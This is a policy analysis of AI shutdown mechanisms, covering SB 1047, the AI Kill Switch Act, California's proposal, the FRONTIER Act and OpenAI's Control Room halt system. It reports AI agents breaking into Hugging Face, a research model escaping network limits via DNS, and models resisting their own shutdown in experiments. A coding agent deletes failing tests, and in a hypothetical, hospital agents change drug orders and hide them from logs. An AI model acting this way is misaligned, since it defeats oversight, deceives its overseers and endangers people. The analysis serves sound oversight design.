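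Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face intrusion accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, which SB 53 also forbids, but the suit does not rely on that law. The first large case over a frontier model's conduct will therefore show little about whether the new duties work.

Chinese developers offer a rough comparison, because China's binding rules mainly govern AI applications and do not require companies to publish risk assessments for powerful models. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reported on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results out by launch day. The figures suggest that developers elsewhere will not necessarily publish safety results voluntarily, but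 they cannot measure the effect of California's SB 53, because they include many models far too small for the law to cover, SemiAnalysis gave no American figure, and the leading American laboratories published safety reports before they had to.

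## Requiring developers to be able to shut a model down

A developer can keep a promise to withdraw a dangerous model only if it has the technical means to stop the model. SB 1047 would have required developers to have those means before training began, and Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest companies to have them. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it remains dangerously unclear what lawmakers want a kill switch to shut off. A developer can stop some parts of a model's operation within seconds but cannot stop others, so the word "switch" can mislead by suggesting a single device.

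### The parts of a shutdown

During training, scheduling software spreads the work over thousands of chips and regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current weights. The developer can end the job at any moment and later resume from the last checkpoint. If the $139 million training run priced above occupies 32,000 chips for 90 days and saves a checkpoint every half hour, an abrupt halt wastes at most 16,000 chip-hours, or $32,000. Leaving the chips idle for two weeks would cost far more, about $21.5 million. Being able to halt a run matters for safety because a model in reinforcement learning may already be writing code and using tools.

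Running a trained model to get answers from it is called inference. The model produces one token at a time, and each token requires a new computation on the developer's servers. If the servers reject the next request or end the program that runs the model, the model produces nothing more.

Ending user access is a narrower step. The developer cancels accounts or the digital keys that customers' software uses to identify itself. It can cut off one customer or all of them while the model keeps running for the developer's own staff.

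Agents are harder to stop. An agent is a model joined to an ordinary program, which carries out the model's instructions and reports back. When the model stops answering, the agent takes no new steps, but the scripts it has started keep running, the tasks it has scheduled still run, and the logins it has opened stay open. Somebody has to find and end those separately, often on a machine that belongs to someone else.

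Cloud companies and some large customers also run copies of a model in their own data centers. The developer may be able to shut these copies down remotely, or it may only have a contractual right to ask the operator to do so.

### "Full shutdown" in SB 1047

The California Legislature defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of the training of a covered model, a covered model "controlled by a developer", and all derivatives under a developer's control. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, so the definition covered most versions that a developer runs for its customers. It did not require anyone to delete the weights, and a developer could restart the model later. It also did not mention scripts or logins that an agent leaves behind.

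In June 2024, the Assembly privacy committee summarized an earlier version that defined a full shutdown as stopping "any" of the three, so a developer could have argued that the ability to halt training was enough. That version also did not limit covered models to those in the developer's control, so it might have included a stolen copy. The final text corrected both problems.

However, it left "controlled" undefined. A developer plainly controls a copy on its own servers but not a stolen one, and whether it controls a copy in a cloud company's data center could depend on the contract. A developer could have narrowed its duty by signing a contract that left the shutdown decision to the cloud company. A drafter could prevent this by defining control as any legal right or technical means to stop a copy, and by forbidding developers to sign those rights away.

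The bill required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", but it also left "promptly" undefined and set no time limit. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, it did not prescribe how to carry out a shutdown. That freedom was sensible in 2024, since no public benchmark existed. Developers also had to describe in detail, in their safety protocols, the conditions under which they would shut a model down, so the public would have learned something about their plans.

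The bill required developers to consider, "as appropriate", whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but only when they were enacting the shutdown. By then it would be too late to build a way to stop only part of the service, or to help a hospital prepare a substitute. The clause would have done more good as a design requirement that made developers identify critical customers before signing them up.

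### The duties on computing clusters

SB 1047 also put duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters, because a developer with bad intentions will not shut down its own model. The duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator then had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and how to reach it;
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model;
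- check this information again before each use if the customer kept coming back;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer managed its work, with dates and times;
- be able to shut down promptly any resources on which the customer was training or operating models.

Operators had to keep records of these steps for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request. The penalty for a first violation was at most $50,000, and total penalties for related violations could not exceed $10 million.

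The June version required operators to be able to cut off resources only if a customer was using them to train a covered model. Adding "operate" was an improvement, since a finished model may be more dangerous than one in training. But the duties still applied only when a customer had enough computing power for training, and running a model takes far less. Someone who stole a model's weights could have run them on a few rented servers without triggering any of these checks.

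The clause also set no time period for counting a customer's computing resources. A customer with 3,000 chips would need about 2.6 years to complete the 69 million chip-hours in the example above, and it was unclear whether that customer had "sufficient" resources on the first day, after 2.6 years or never. A customer could also have rented half of what it needed from each of two operators, and neither would have known the total. Fixing this would have required operators to share records, which raises privacy problems that the bill did not address.

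### Graded controls in Lieu's bill

Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require a covered company to maintain the ability to stop inference, terminate user access, suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk, and shut the technology down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would turn these requirements into a rule within 90 days of enactment and revise it every year.

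The Secretary must also consider requiring graduated measures that match the severity and urgency of the danger. A developer might slow the model down, give it less computing power or disable one of its capabilities. It might also move whatever depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. These partial measures are the bill's main advance over SB 1047, although the Secretary could decide not to require them.

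| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Halting training | Required | Not mentioned |
| Stopping the model's answers | Required | Required |
| Cutting off selected users | Not mentioned | Required |
| Partial measures | Not mentioned | Secretary must consider them |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Developer considers it during a shutdown | Secretary considers it when writing the rule |
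| Companies that rent out computing power | Must be able to cut off large customers | No separate duty |

An incident in 2026 showed why selective controls matter. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so it had to shut the models off worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Lieu's bill would not necessarily have prevented this, because it would require companies to suspend accounts that someone has already identified, but not to know who their users are.

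The bill doesn't mention training, which is a more serious gap. "Shut down such technology" might include stopping a training run, but a company could argue that the bill applies to companies that offer their technology to others, and that a half-trained model is not yet on offer. Models can cause harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. A drafter who wants the requirement to apply before release should name both training and internal use, as SB 1047 did for training.

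The binding rule is due within 90 days, but the Secretary has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for how to carry out a shutdown. So companies could have to comply for three months before they see the government's technical advice.

### What the state laws require instead

SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 do not require a developer to be able to stop a model, either in training or after release. Their closest requirement is that a large developer describe in its framework how it responds to critical safety incidents. The developer could promise a system for halting models, but it could also describe an investigation by senior staff without saying how they would stop a model.

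*AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes the three laws as dealing with oversight, transparency and accountability, and calls on Congress and the president to act as well. The description is fair. A developer could comply fully with all three laws and still have no way to stop a model it had lost control of.

### Copies outside the developer's control

No law can enable a developer to shut down copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and SB 1047's shutdown duty did not cover them. A website that hosts the weights can remove them, which slows further copying but does not affect existing copies.

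Developers can effectively stop an open-weight model only before they release it. A shutdown requirement therefore gives the public some protection against a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but almost none against an open one. It might also make open release more attractive to a company that dislikes the duty, because the duty doesn't extend to copies outside the developer's control.

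Shutting down one closed model may also achieve less if similar ones are freely available. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece against the June shutdown, notes that the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released comparable models, Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, at about the same time. It concedes that this does not prove they were as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. The argument is strong if the shutdown is meant to keep people from getting a capability, but much weaker if the problem is one model's own behavior, because another company's model will not necessarily share the fault.

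Some proposals would build the shutdown control into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid authorization. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) calls this the ultimate kill switch. In principle, it could stop a downloaded copy of a model by denying it computing power. In September 2025 Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, made a more modest proposal. He called for real-time kill switches inside AI clusters because current safety software is built on the assumption that operators can always shut off the hardware, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*. Neither approach would affect chips already sold, and a licensing system for chips would give whoever issues the licenses enormous power over ordinary computing.

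### Agents on other people's machines

Agents often run on their users' computers and call the developer's model over the internet, so shutting down the model leaves the agents' programs and passwords in place. Even if OpenAI had shut down all its models during the Hugging Face intrusion, Hugging Face would still have had to find and remove the code that OpenAI's agents had started on its own machines.

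Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells Agent Kill Switch, a product for companies that use AI agents. According to Axios, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs, such as passwords and access keys. Salesforce says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Blocking credentials is a good approach because it works even if the agent's program is still running. But the product can block only the credentials it manages, so an agent that has created an account elsewhere may keep using that account.

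ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79 percent had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks, the software company that ran the survey, had forecast 60 percent. It sells security software and has an interest in alarming figures, but the result suggests that a duty on developers alone would leave much of the problem with their customers. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act addresses the customers' side by having a federal standards agency develop guidelines for controlling agents.

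Backup models can also undermine a shutdown. Many programs that run agents can switch to another company's model when the first one stops responding. This is useful during an ordinary outage, but after a safety shutdown the second model could continue a half-finished and possibly harmful plan a few seconds later, using the same passwords. The developer should therefore send a distinct signal for customers' software to halt the task and wait for a person.

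### Services that depend on the model

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that workflows built around a model could fail overnight, and that a shutdown triggered too aggressively or without clear standards could cause economic harm. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks small companies are most exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Both recommend that businesses first list where they use AI, then prepare a fallback for their most important processes. Barlet also expects clear rules to make companies more willing to adopt AI, because he thinks uncertainty deters them more than regulation does.

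The headline of a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), makes a much stronger claim. A switch could cause a disaster if, for example, an attacker took it over and cut off every customer at once. That risk is a good reason to require two people's approval for a full shutdown and to keep the controls away from ordinary company accounts. But a large service already has central systems whose failure would interrupt it, so the risk is a poor reason to have no switch.

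These drawbacks are a strong argument for graded controls. If managers can only shut a model down completely, they will hesitate to do it, and will hesitate longest with the models that the most people rely on.

### What companies have built

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the best public evidence on how hard it is to stop a model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August while smaller ones continued. That month, OpenAI also said it would pause activity flagged by its monitoring unless someone cleared it as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

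In September an OpenAI research model got around the internet restrictions on its training environment and reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. A monitor flagged this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, which led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again, until October 1.

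On November 9 the company announced a central halt system for its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* promises to stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works like this:

1. A researcher who starts a job gets a unique number for it from the central service. If the job involves agents, it must also have an approved safety case, a written argument that it is safe to run.
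2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with the central service whether the job may continue.
4. If a researcher or a monitoring system has ordered a halt, the engine refuses the request.

The delay occurs because the engines briefly store recent permissions to avoid overloading the central service. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. The company put the check in the inference engines because they are few and uniform, while research code is scattered and changes constantly (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). If the central service fails, the engines refuse all requests, a design called "fail-closed". OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, according to The Insider.

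This design is valuable because it does not depend on the model's cooperation. Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance* describes experiments in which some models interfered with their own shutdown, even when researchers explicitly told them to allow it.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research program around a model may keep running after a halt, although it gets no more answers from the model. OpenAI has not published independent test results, how often it has used the system, or how many alerts were false. The 35-second figure applies only to research. OpenAI has separate tools for taking down the models it offers the public.

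Timing starts only when the order to stop arrives, and in September most of the delay came before that. A final step of 35 seconds would have been about 0.4 percent of the two and a half hours. Cutting that step to zero will achieve little if reviewers are still unsure whether they should act. A law that sets a time limit should therefore start counting at the first credible alert, and a developer should decide in advance who may halt a job without asking anyone.

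OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) presents safety as several layers, of which stopping a job is only one. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to escape from the test environments to find weaknesses. This is the right order of priorities, because an agent can do a great deal in 35 seconds and a halt cannot undo it.

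### Shutting down a model that serves hospitals

Suppose 300 hospitals use one developer's model to draft clinical notes, sort patients' messages by urgency, and run agents that book operating rooms and reorder medicines. The hospitals send 40 requests a second: 26 to the developer's own servers, 12 to a cloud company that hosts the model, and 2 to licensed copies that a few hospitals run themselves. At nine on a weekday morning, the developer learns that the agents have been changing drug orders and keeping the changes out of the logs, so it orders a full shutdown.

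| Part of the service | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | All output, after 35 seconds | Nothing |
| Cloud company's servers | All output, after 20 minutes, once engineers there confirm the order | Normal service until then |
| Licensed copies | Nothing until each hospital acts | Full service, including the fault |
| Agents | New instructions, once their copy of the model stops | Orders already sent, scheduled tasks and open logins |
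| Hospitals' own records | Nothing | Staff can still read and write them by hand |

After the order, the model still produces

26 × 35 = 910 answers on the developer's servers, and

12 × 1,200 = 14,400 answers on the cloud company's.

About 94 percent of these late answers come from the cloud company, although it handles less than a third of the traffic. Cutting its delay from 20 minutes to two would prevent 12,960 answers, while cutting the developer's delay to zero would prevent only 910. The licensed copies add another 7,200 answers an hour until the hospitals turn them off.

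The shutdown also creates work. Say one hospital group gets 900 patient messages an hour and has ten nurses who can each sort 30. They handle 300, so the backlog grows by 600 an hour and reaches 2,400 by one in the afternoon. If the nurses take messages in order, a patient who writes about chest pain at that point waits eight hours. An emergency phone line or a crude keyword filter could help a lot, but only if the hospital group has set it up beforehand.

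Graded controls are a better first step than a full shutdown. The developer could disable drug ordering, cancel the agents' logins, and move note-taking and message sorting to an earlier version of the model. But this model has hidden its actions, so the developer can't assume that the fault is confined to drug orders. Switching to an earlier version is safe only if the developer has evidence that it lacks the fault. Without that evidence, a full shutdown is right, and the hospitals need their fallback immediately.

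OpenAI's fail-closed design, which stops every job when the halt system breaks, would also need rethinking for such a service. Stopping every job causes some delay in research but would create a medical emergency in a hospital, so the service might instead fall back to a limited mode without agents.

A drill should measure:

- the time from the first alert to a decision, and whether the person on duty knew that they had the authority to make it;
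- the time from the decision to the last answer, separately for the developer, the cloud company and each licensed copy;
- any running copies that were missing from the developer's inventory;
- what the agents did after the order, including tasks they left half finished, such as a canceled drug order with no replacement;
- how soon each hospital's fallback worked, and how large the backlog grew;
- whether the logs and weights survived for investigators, and how long a safe restart took.

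The developer can practice the shutdown first with simulated hospitals and then with one willing ward at a time, while extra nurses are present. The hospitals should know the date, but the engineers on duty should not, because the September delay came from people who were unsure what to do.

Neither SB 1047 nor Lieu's bill expressly requires a shutdown drill. SB 1047 would have made developers reevaluate their capabilities every year, which a cautious company might have taken to include testing its shutdown switch. Under Lieu's bill, the government would check that a shutdown had worked only after ordering one, so the first full test could come during an emergency. The bill does excuse a technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it, so a company would risk little by running a drill and finding that its switch fails.

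## Giving a government the power to order a shutdown

A developer with a working shutdown system may still refuse to use it, or take too long to decide. An emergency shutdown order lets a government make the decision instead. Neither Congress nor any state has passed a law specifically for such orders, but in June 2026 the federal government forced two models off the market without such a law. Klaassen and Frazier ask what a kill switch would shut off, who would activate it and when that would be justified. The proposals in Congress and California differ on who could order a shutdown and when.

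### An order without a statute

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the company withdrew both worldwide. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. Under those rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rules also let the department impose a license requirement at once by letter. It had sent such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to a model before.

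Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but uncertain. People who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, and export controls have not traditionally applied to foreign customers of American online software. In January the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow trick that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

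No judge weighed these accounts. According to HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, Anthropic cooperated with the government instead of suing. It regained permission to serve a few vetted users on June 26, and the government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter" and argued that Congress must set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar two days before the letter arrived. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that he called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party and a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favoritism.

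### How much evidence an order needs

A drafter has to decide who may give an order, on what evidence and against which systems. The law should also specify which milder steps come first, how long the order lasts and how a court reviews it. These choices depend on each other, as a simple calculation shows. If an order prevents a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability p, it is worth giving when it costs less than p × L. Suppose the threatened loss is $10 billion and a full shutdown costs customers $50 million a day. A five-day shutdown is then worthwhile if the probability of the loss exceeds

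(5 × $50 million) ÷ $10 billion = 2.5%,

but a 90-day shutdown is worthwhile only above 45%. Disabling a single capability for five days, at a tenth of the daily cost, makes sense at 0.25%. An order that might fail needs a higher probability in each case. A law with one standard of proof will therefore be too strict for brief, partial orders or too lax for long, complete ones.

Officials will rarely know such probabilities. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that refineries and chemical plants have emergency shutdown systems, which halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. An engineer can set a pressure limit for a tank in advance. There is no comparable measurement for AI models, so the law has to rely on somebody's judgment and limit the damage if that judgment is wrong.

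### Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23 as H.R. 9917. It would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. An order would work as follows:

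1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who do not have to agree.
2. If the Secretary determines that a covered incident "has occurred", the Secretary may order the company to take action proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy.
3. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable. It must preserve the model's weights and operating data, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied.
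4. The government checks this with an audit, operating data or an inspection.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal.
6. The company may also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the company would remain responsible for stopping the model and Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers. This keeps dangerous controls out of the government's hands, but it also makes an order useless if the company has lost control of the model. The opinion piece in the Washington Examiner describes a hypothetical case in which an AI attacking the power grid has changed the passwords on its own servers. The bill gives the Secretary no express authority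 over the cloud company or the data center, which might still be able to cut the power.

The bill does not set an expiry date for an order or require the Secretary to lift it when the danger has passed. The Secretary must report the determination to Congress, but has no deadline for doing so and does not have to give the company written reasons. A company could win reconsideration in a week or wait months for the court to rule.

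The words "has occurred" also prevent the Secretary from acting on a warning. If tests show that a model already on sale can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the Secretary must still wait for an incident.

In other respects the trigger is far too easy to meet. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, which is enough for a covered incident, and users see this regularly. A Secretary who wanted to act against a particular company could probably find a covered incident on most days. The main remaining limit is that the order must be proportionate, and a court might take months to enforce that.

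One of the permitted orders lets the Secretary tell a company to suspend an account or user that the Secretary has identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. Terms of service cover many trivial matters, so a drafter should limit this clause to accounts connected with the incident.

### What defiance would cost

Violating the act would cost a company up to $2 million a day, and violating the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. The Secretary could impose either penalty only after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and would have to consider its good faith and past record.

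Neither figure rises with the company's size. A company that earns $500 million a year takes in $1.4 million a day, so the higher penalty would be almost fifteen times its daily revenue. A company that earns $20 billion a year takes in $55 million a day and could pay the penalty and keep going, at least for a while. The Secretary can also refer the matter to the Attorney General to sue, and a large company would have more to fear from a court injunction than from the daily fine.

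The higher penalty applies to every duty in the emergency provisions. A company that stopped its model within a minute but neglected to notify its users could face the same maximum as one that ignored the order. Meanwhile, the clause that forgives technical defects corrected within 30 days makes no exception for emergencies. A company that blamed a faulty shutdown system could claim a month's grace, worth up to

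30 × $20 million = $600 million

in penalties, while the model kept running. This clause is useful for drills but should not apply once the Secretary has given an order.

### The two incidents behind the bill

Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), claims that the bill addresses that intrusion and the danger that led to the June order against Anthropic. On a close reading, the bill may not cover either one.

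OpenAI could argue that the bill's exclusion for structured testing covers the whole intrusion. It could also rely on the bill's coverage test, which requires a company to operate a covered technology, make "such technology" available to others, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) described the models involved as experimental. If each model counts as a separate technology, an experimental model has no customers and no revenue, so the Secretary cannot order anything.

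That reading would exempt nearly every new model. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the bill could not cover it before January 2028. A court might therefore read "technology" to mean a company's AI systems in general. OpenAI would then be covered because of its commercial products, and the Secretary could give orders about its unreleased models too. Congress could remove the doubt by counting a company's total revenue from AI and naming internal use in the definition.

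Even then, an order might have come too late to stop the intrusion, which was over by the time OpenAI made it public. An order could still have kept the models off until OpenAI repaired its test environment.

The danger in the June case was that users could get past a model's safeguards. Based on the public facts, nobody had died, losses were far below $100 million, and the model had not hidden anything or resisted its developer, so the Secretary would have had no covered incident to cite. But Commerce could still have sent the same export letter, because the bill does not restrict any other federal power.

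### California's proposal

Newsom vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024 but changed his mind after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. On September 18, 2026, he gave two state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes to the law, including a way to require a kill switch, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

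The result was a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, whom the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists:

- Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive who became the White House's first chief digital officer;
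- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and the design of regulation;
- Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy;
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarizes a report that proposes letting state officials order an immediate halt if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control of a model. The report has no legal force, and the state does not have this power today. Under the proposal, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would bind the company while a court reviewed it, although the company could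 ask for a temporary injunction. After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate, draw lessons and update its safety guidance.

The developer would have to act first. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as applying when a company refuses to contain a system. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* also includes cases in which the company cannot. Companies would prepare containment plans with their cloud providers and have independent experts test them regularly, partly to make sure that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. According to the report, a complete shutdown is a last resort, and copies already running on independent servers are hard to stop.

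It is sensible to let the developer act first, since its engineers know the system and can usually act faster than an official. But a company that says it is "working on it" has neither refused nor failed to act. A bill based on the report should therefore set a deadline after which the state may intervene. For a model that is attacking other people's computers, the deadline could perhaps be an hour.

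California's threshold is better than Lieu's because it would let officials act before harm occurs, but its standard of compelling evidence is harder to defend. Few people would call a 5 percent chance of disaster compelling evidence, yet in the calculation above that chance would easily justify a five-day shutdown. A lower standard for the first few days, followed by a much stricter one, would fit the costs better.

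A shutdown order needs to stay in force during review, because an escaped agent can do most of its damage before a judge has read the filings. The option of a temporary injunction keeps the government's power from being unlimited. The later investigation should also help, provided the investigators did not recommend the order.

The report also proposes a power to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. This would work more like an ordinary regulation than an emergency order, because the danger builds up over months. A proposed California ballot initiative would create a commission that could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office.

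Legislators can introduce bills from December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra intends to work with them on turning the recommendations into law, Al Bayan reported.

### Suspending development under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, has the most carefully designed power of the three. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power therefore clearly applies to unreleased models, and it has no exclusion for testing. But the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. To use the power in the Hugging Face intrusion, the Secretary would have had to find that the agents might have gone on to cause harm on that scale.

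An order comes in two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, but must first give the company a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time. The company then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order needs written findings, lasts 90 days, and can continue only if the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time.

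Every order must state what would end it, and Congress must receive a copy within three days. An order also applies to fine-tuned copies and, normally, to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. Without that rule, a company could get around an order by distilling the model into a new one. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, half the maximum under Lieu's bill, but anyone who willfully defies an order could also go to prison for up to ten years. Prison would probably worry an executive at a rich company more than a fine.

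Court review is the weak point. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes review by the federal courts in Washington, but under the bill no court can consider a provisional order until a final one follows, except on a constitutional claim. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, no court would ever hear a non-constitutional challenge to it. The June order lasted 18 days, so a similar order could end without any judge examining the evidence. Allowing review of provisional orders after a week or two would place little burden on the government.

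| | AI Kill Switch Act | California report | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials, if the company does not act | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of losing control | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Limit on severity | Proportionate action | Least restrictive measure | Can cover part of a model's use; usually a chance to fix the problem first |
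| Duration | No limit | Until the imminent danger passes | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| During a challenge | Stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders | Stays in force unless a court grants an injunction | Stays in force; no ordinary court review of provisional orders |

### Ordering data centers to stop

Britain has considered a shutdown power over data centers. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* says that the simplest way to stop an AI system is to disconnect users or close the whole data center, because third-party data centers host nearly all current systems. An MP proposed an amendment to upcoming legislation to deal with AI that escapes human control. The government rejected calls for a kill switch, according to Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. That title alludes to the objection that Britain would still be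 exposed to systems built in the United States.

Such an order could work even if the developer had lost its passwords or refused to cooperate, but it would also cut off every unrelated business in the building. Lawmakers could reserve it for cases where an order to the developer has failed, and tell cloud companies in advance how to isolate one customer's machines.

### An order about the hospital model

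Suppose that nobody has died yet in the earlier hospital example, and that the developer denies its agents have been secretly changing drug orders and keeps the model running.

Lieu's bill would let the Secretary act immediately, because the model has concealed its actions from a monitoring mechanism. A proportionate first order would disable drug ordering and leave note-taking running. If the order came on Monday morning, the developer would have until Wednesday morning to ask for reconsideration. If the developer had no answer by the following Monday, the request would count as refused. The order would not bind hospitals that run licensed copies of the model, but the developer would have to warn them.

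California officials could rely on the developer's refusal and the risk of losing control. They would have to show why disabling drug ordering was not enough before stopping the whole service.

The FRONTIER Act, like SB 53, counts only harm from a single incident. Wrong doses in 300 hospitals could easily injure more than 50 people, but whether those injuries counted together would depend on the meaning of "incident". The Secretary would argue that one faulty plan caused all the injuries, while the developer would argue that each hospital was a separate incident. A drafter should add "or a series of related incidents" to the definition.

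### The danger of political misuse

The June order is the best evidence that a shutdown power could be misused for political ends. According to Rozenshtein, the administration had already tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and boasted of having kicked the company out of the Pentagon. Officials may have sincerely feared a cyber weapon, but the process gave outsiders no way to tell whether they did.

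Critics of Lieu's bill can reasonably ask why anyone would give that government another power. Supporters can reply that the government already had one, with almost no rules attached. This is a sound defense of the FRONTIER Act but not of Lieu's bill, which adds a new power and leaves export law as it was. The FRONTIER Act would become the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and an order outside its procedure would be unenforceable. An administration might cite some other reason to avoid the rule, but a company could at least challenge that in court.

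Officials may also decline to use a shutdown power when they should. All three proposals leave the decision to them, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that President Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by requiring the largest developers' licensed outside assessors to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could still do nothing, but there would be a record of the warning.

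### Mistakes and disruption

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. This is persuasive for attacks that last minutes, but less so for a model that hospitals use for weeks before anyone notices a fault. Thierer also expects companies to aim for the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. That is an argument about technical standards. The threat of a shutdown order seems unlikely to make companies less careful, because they would want to avoid one.

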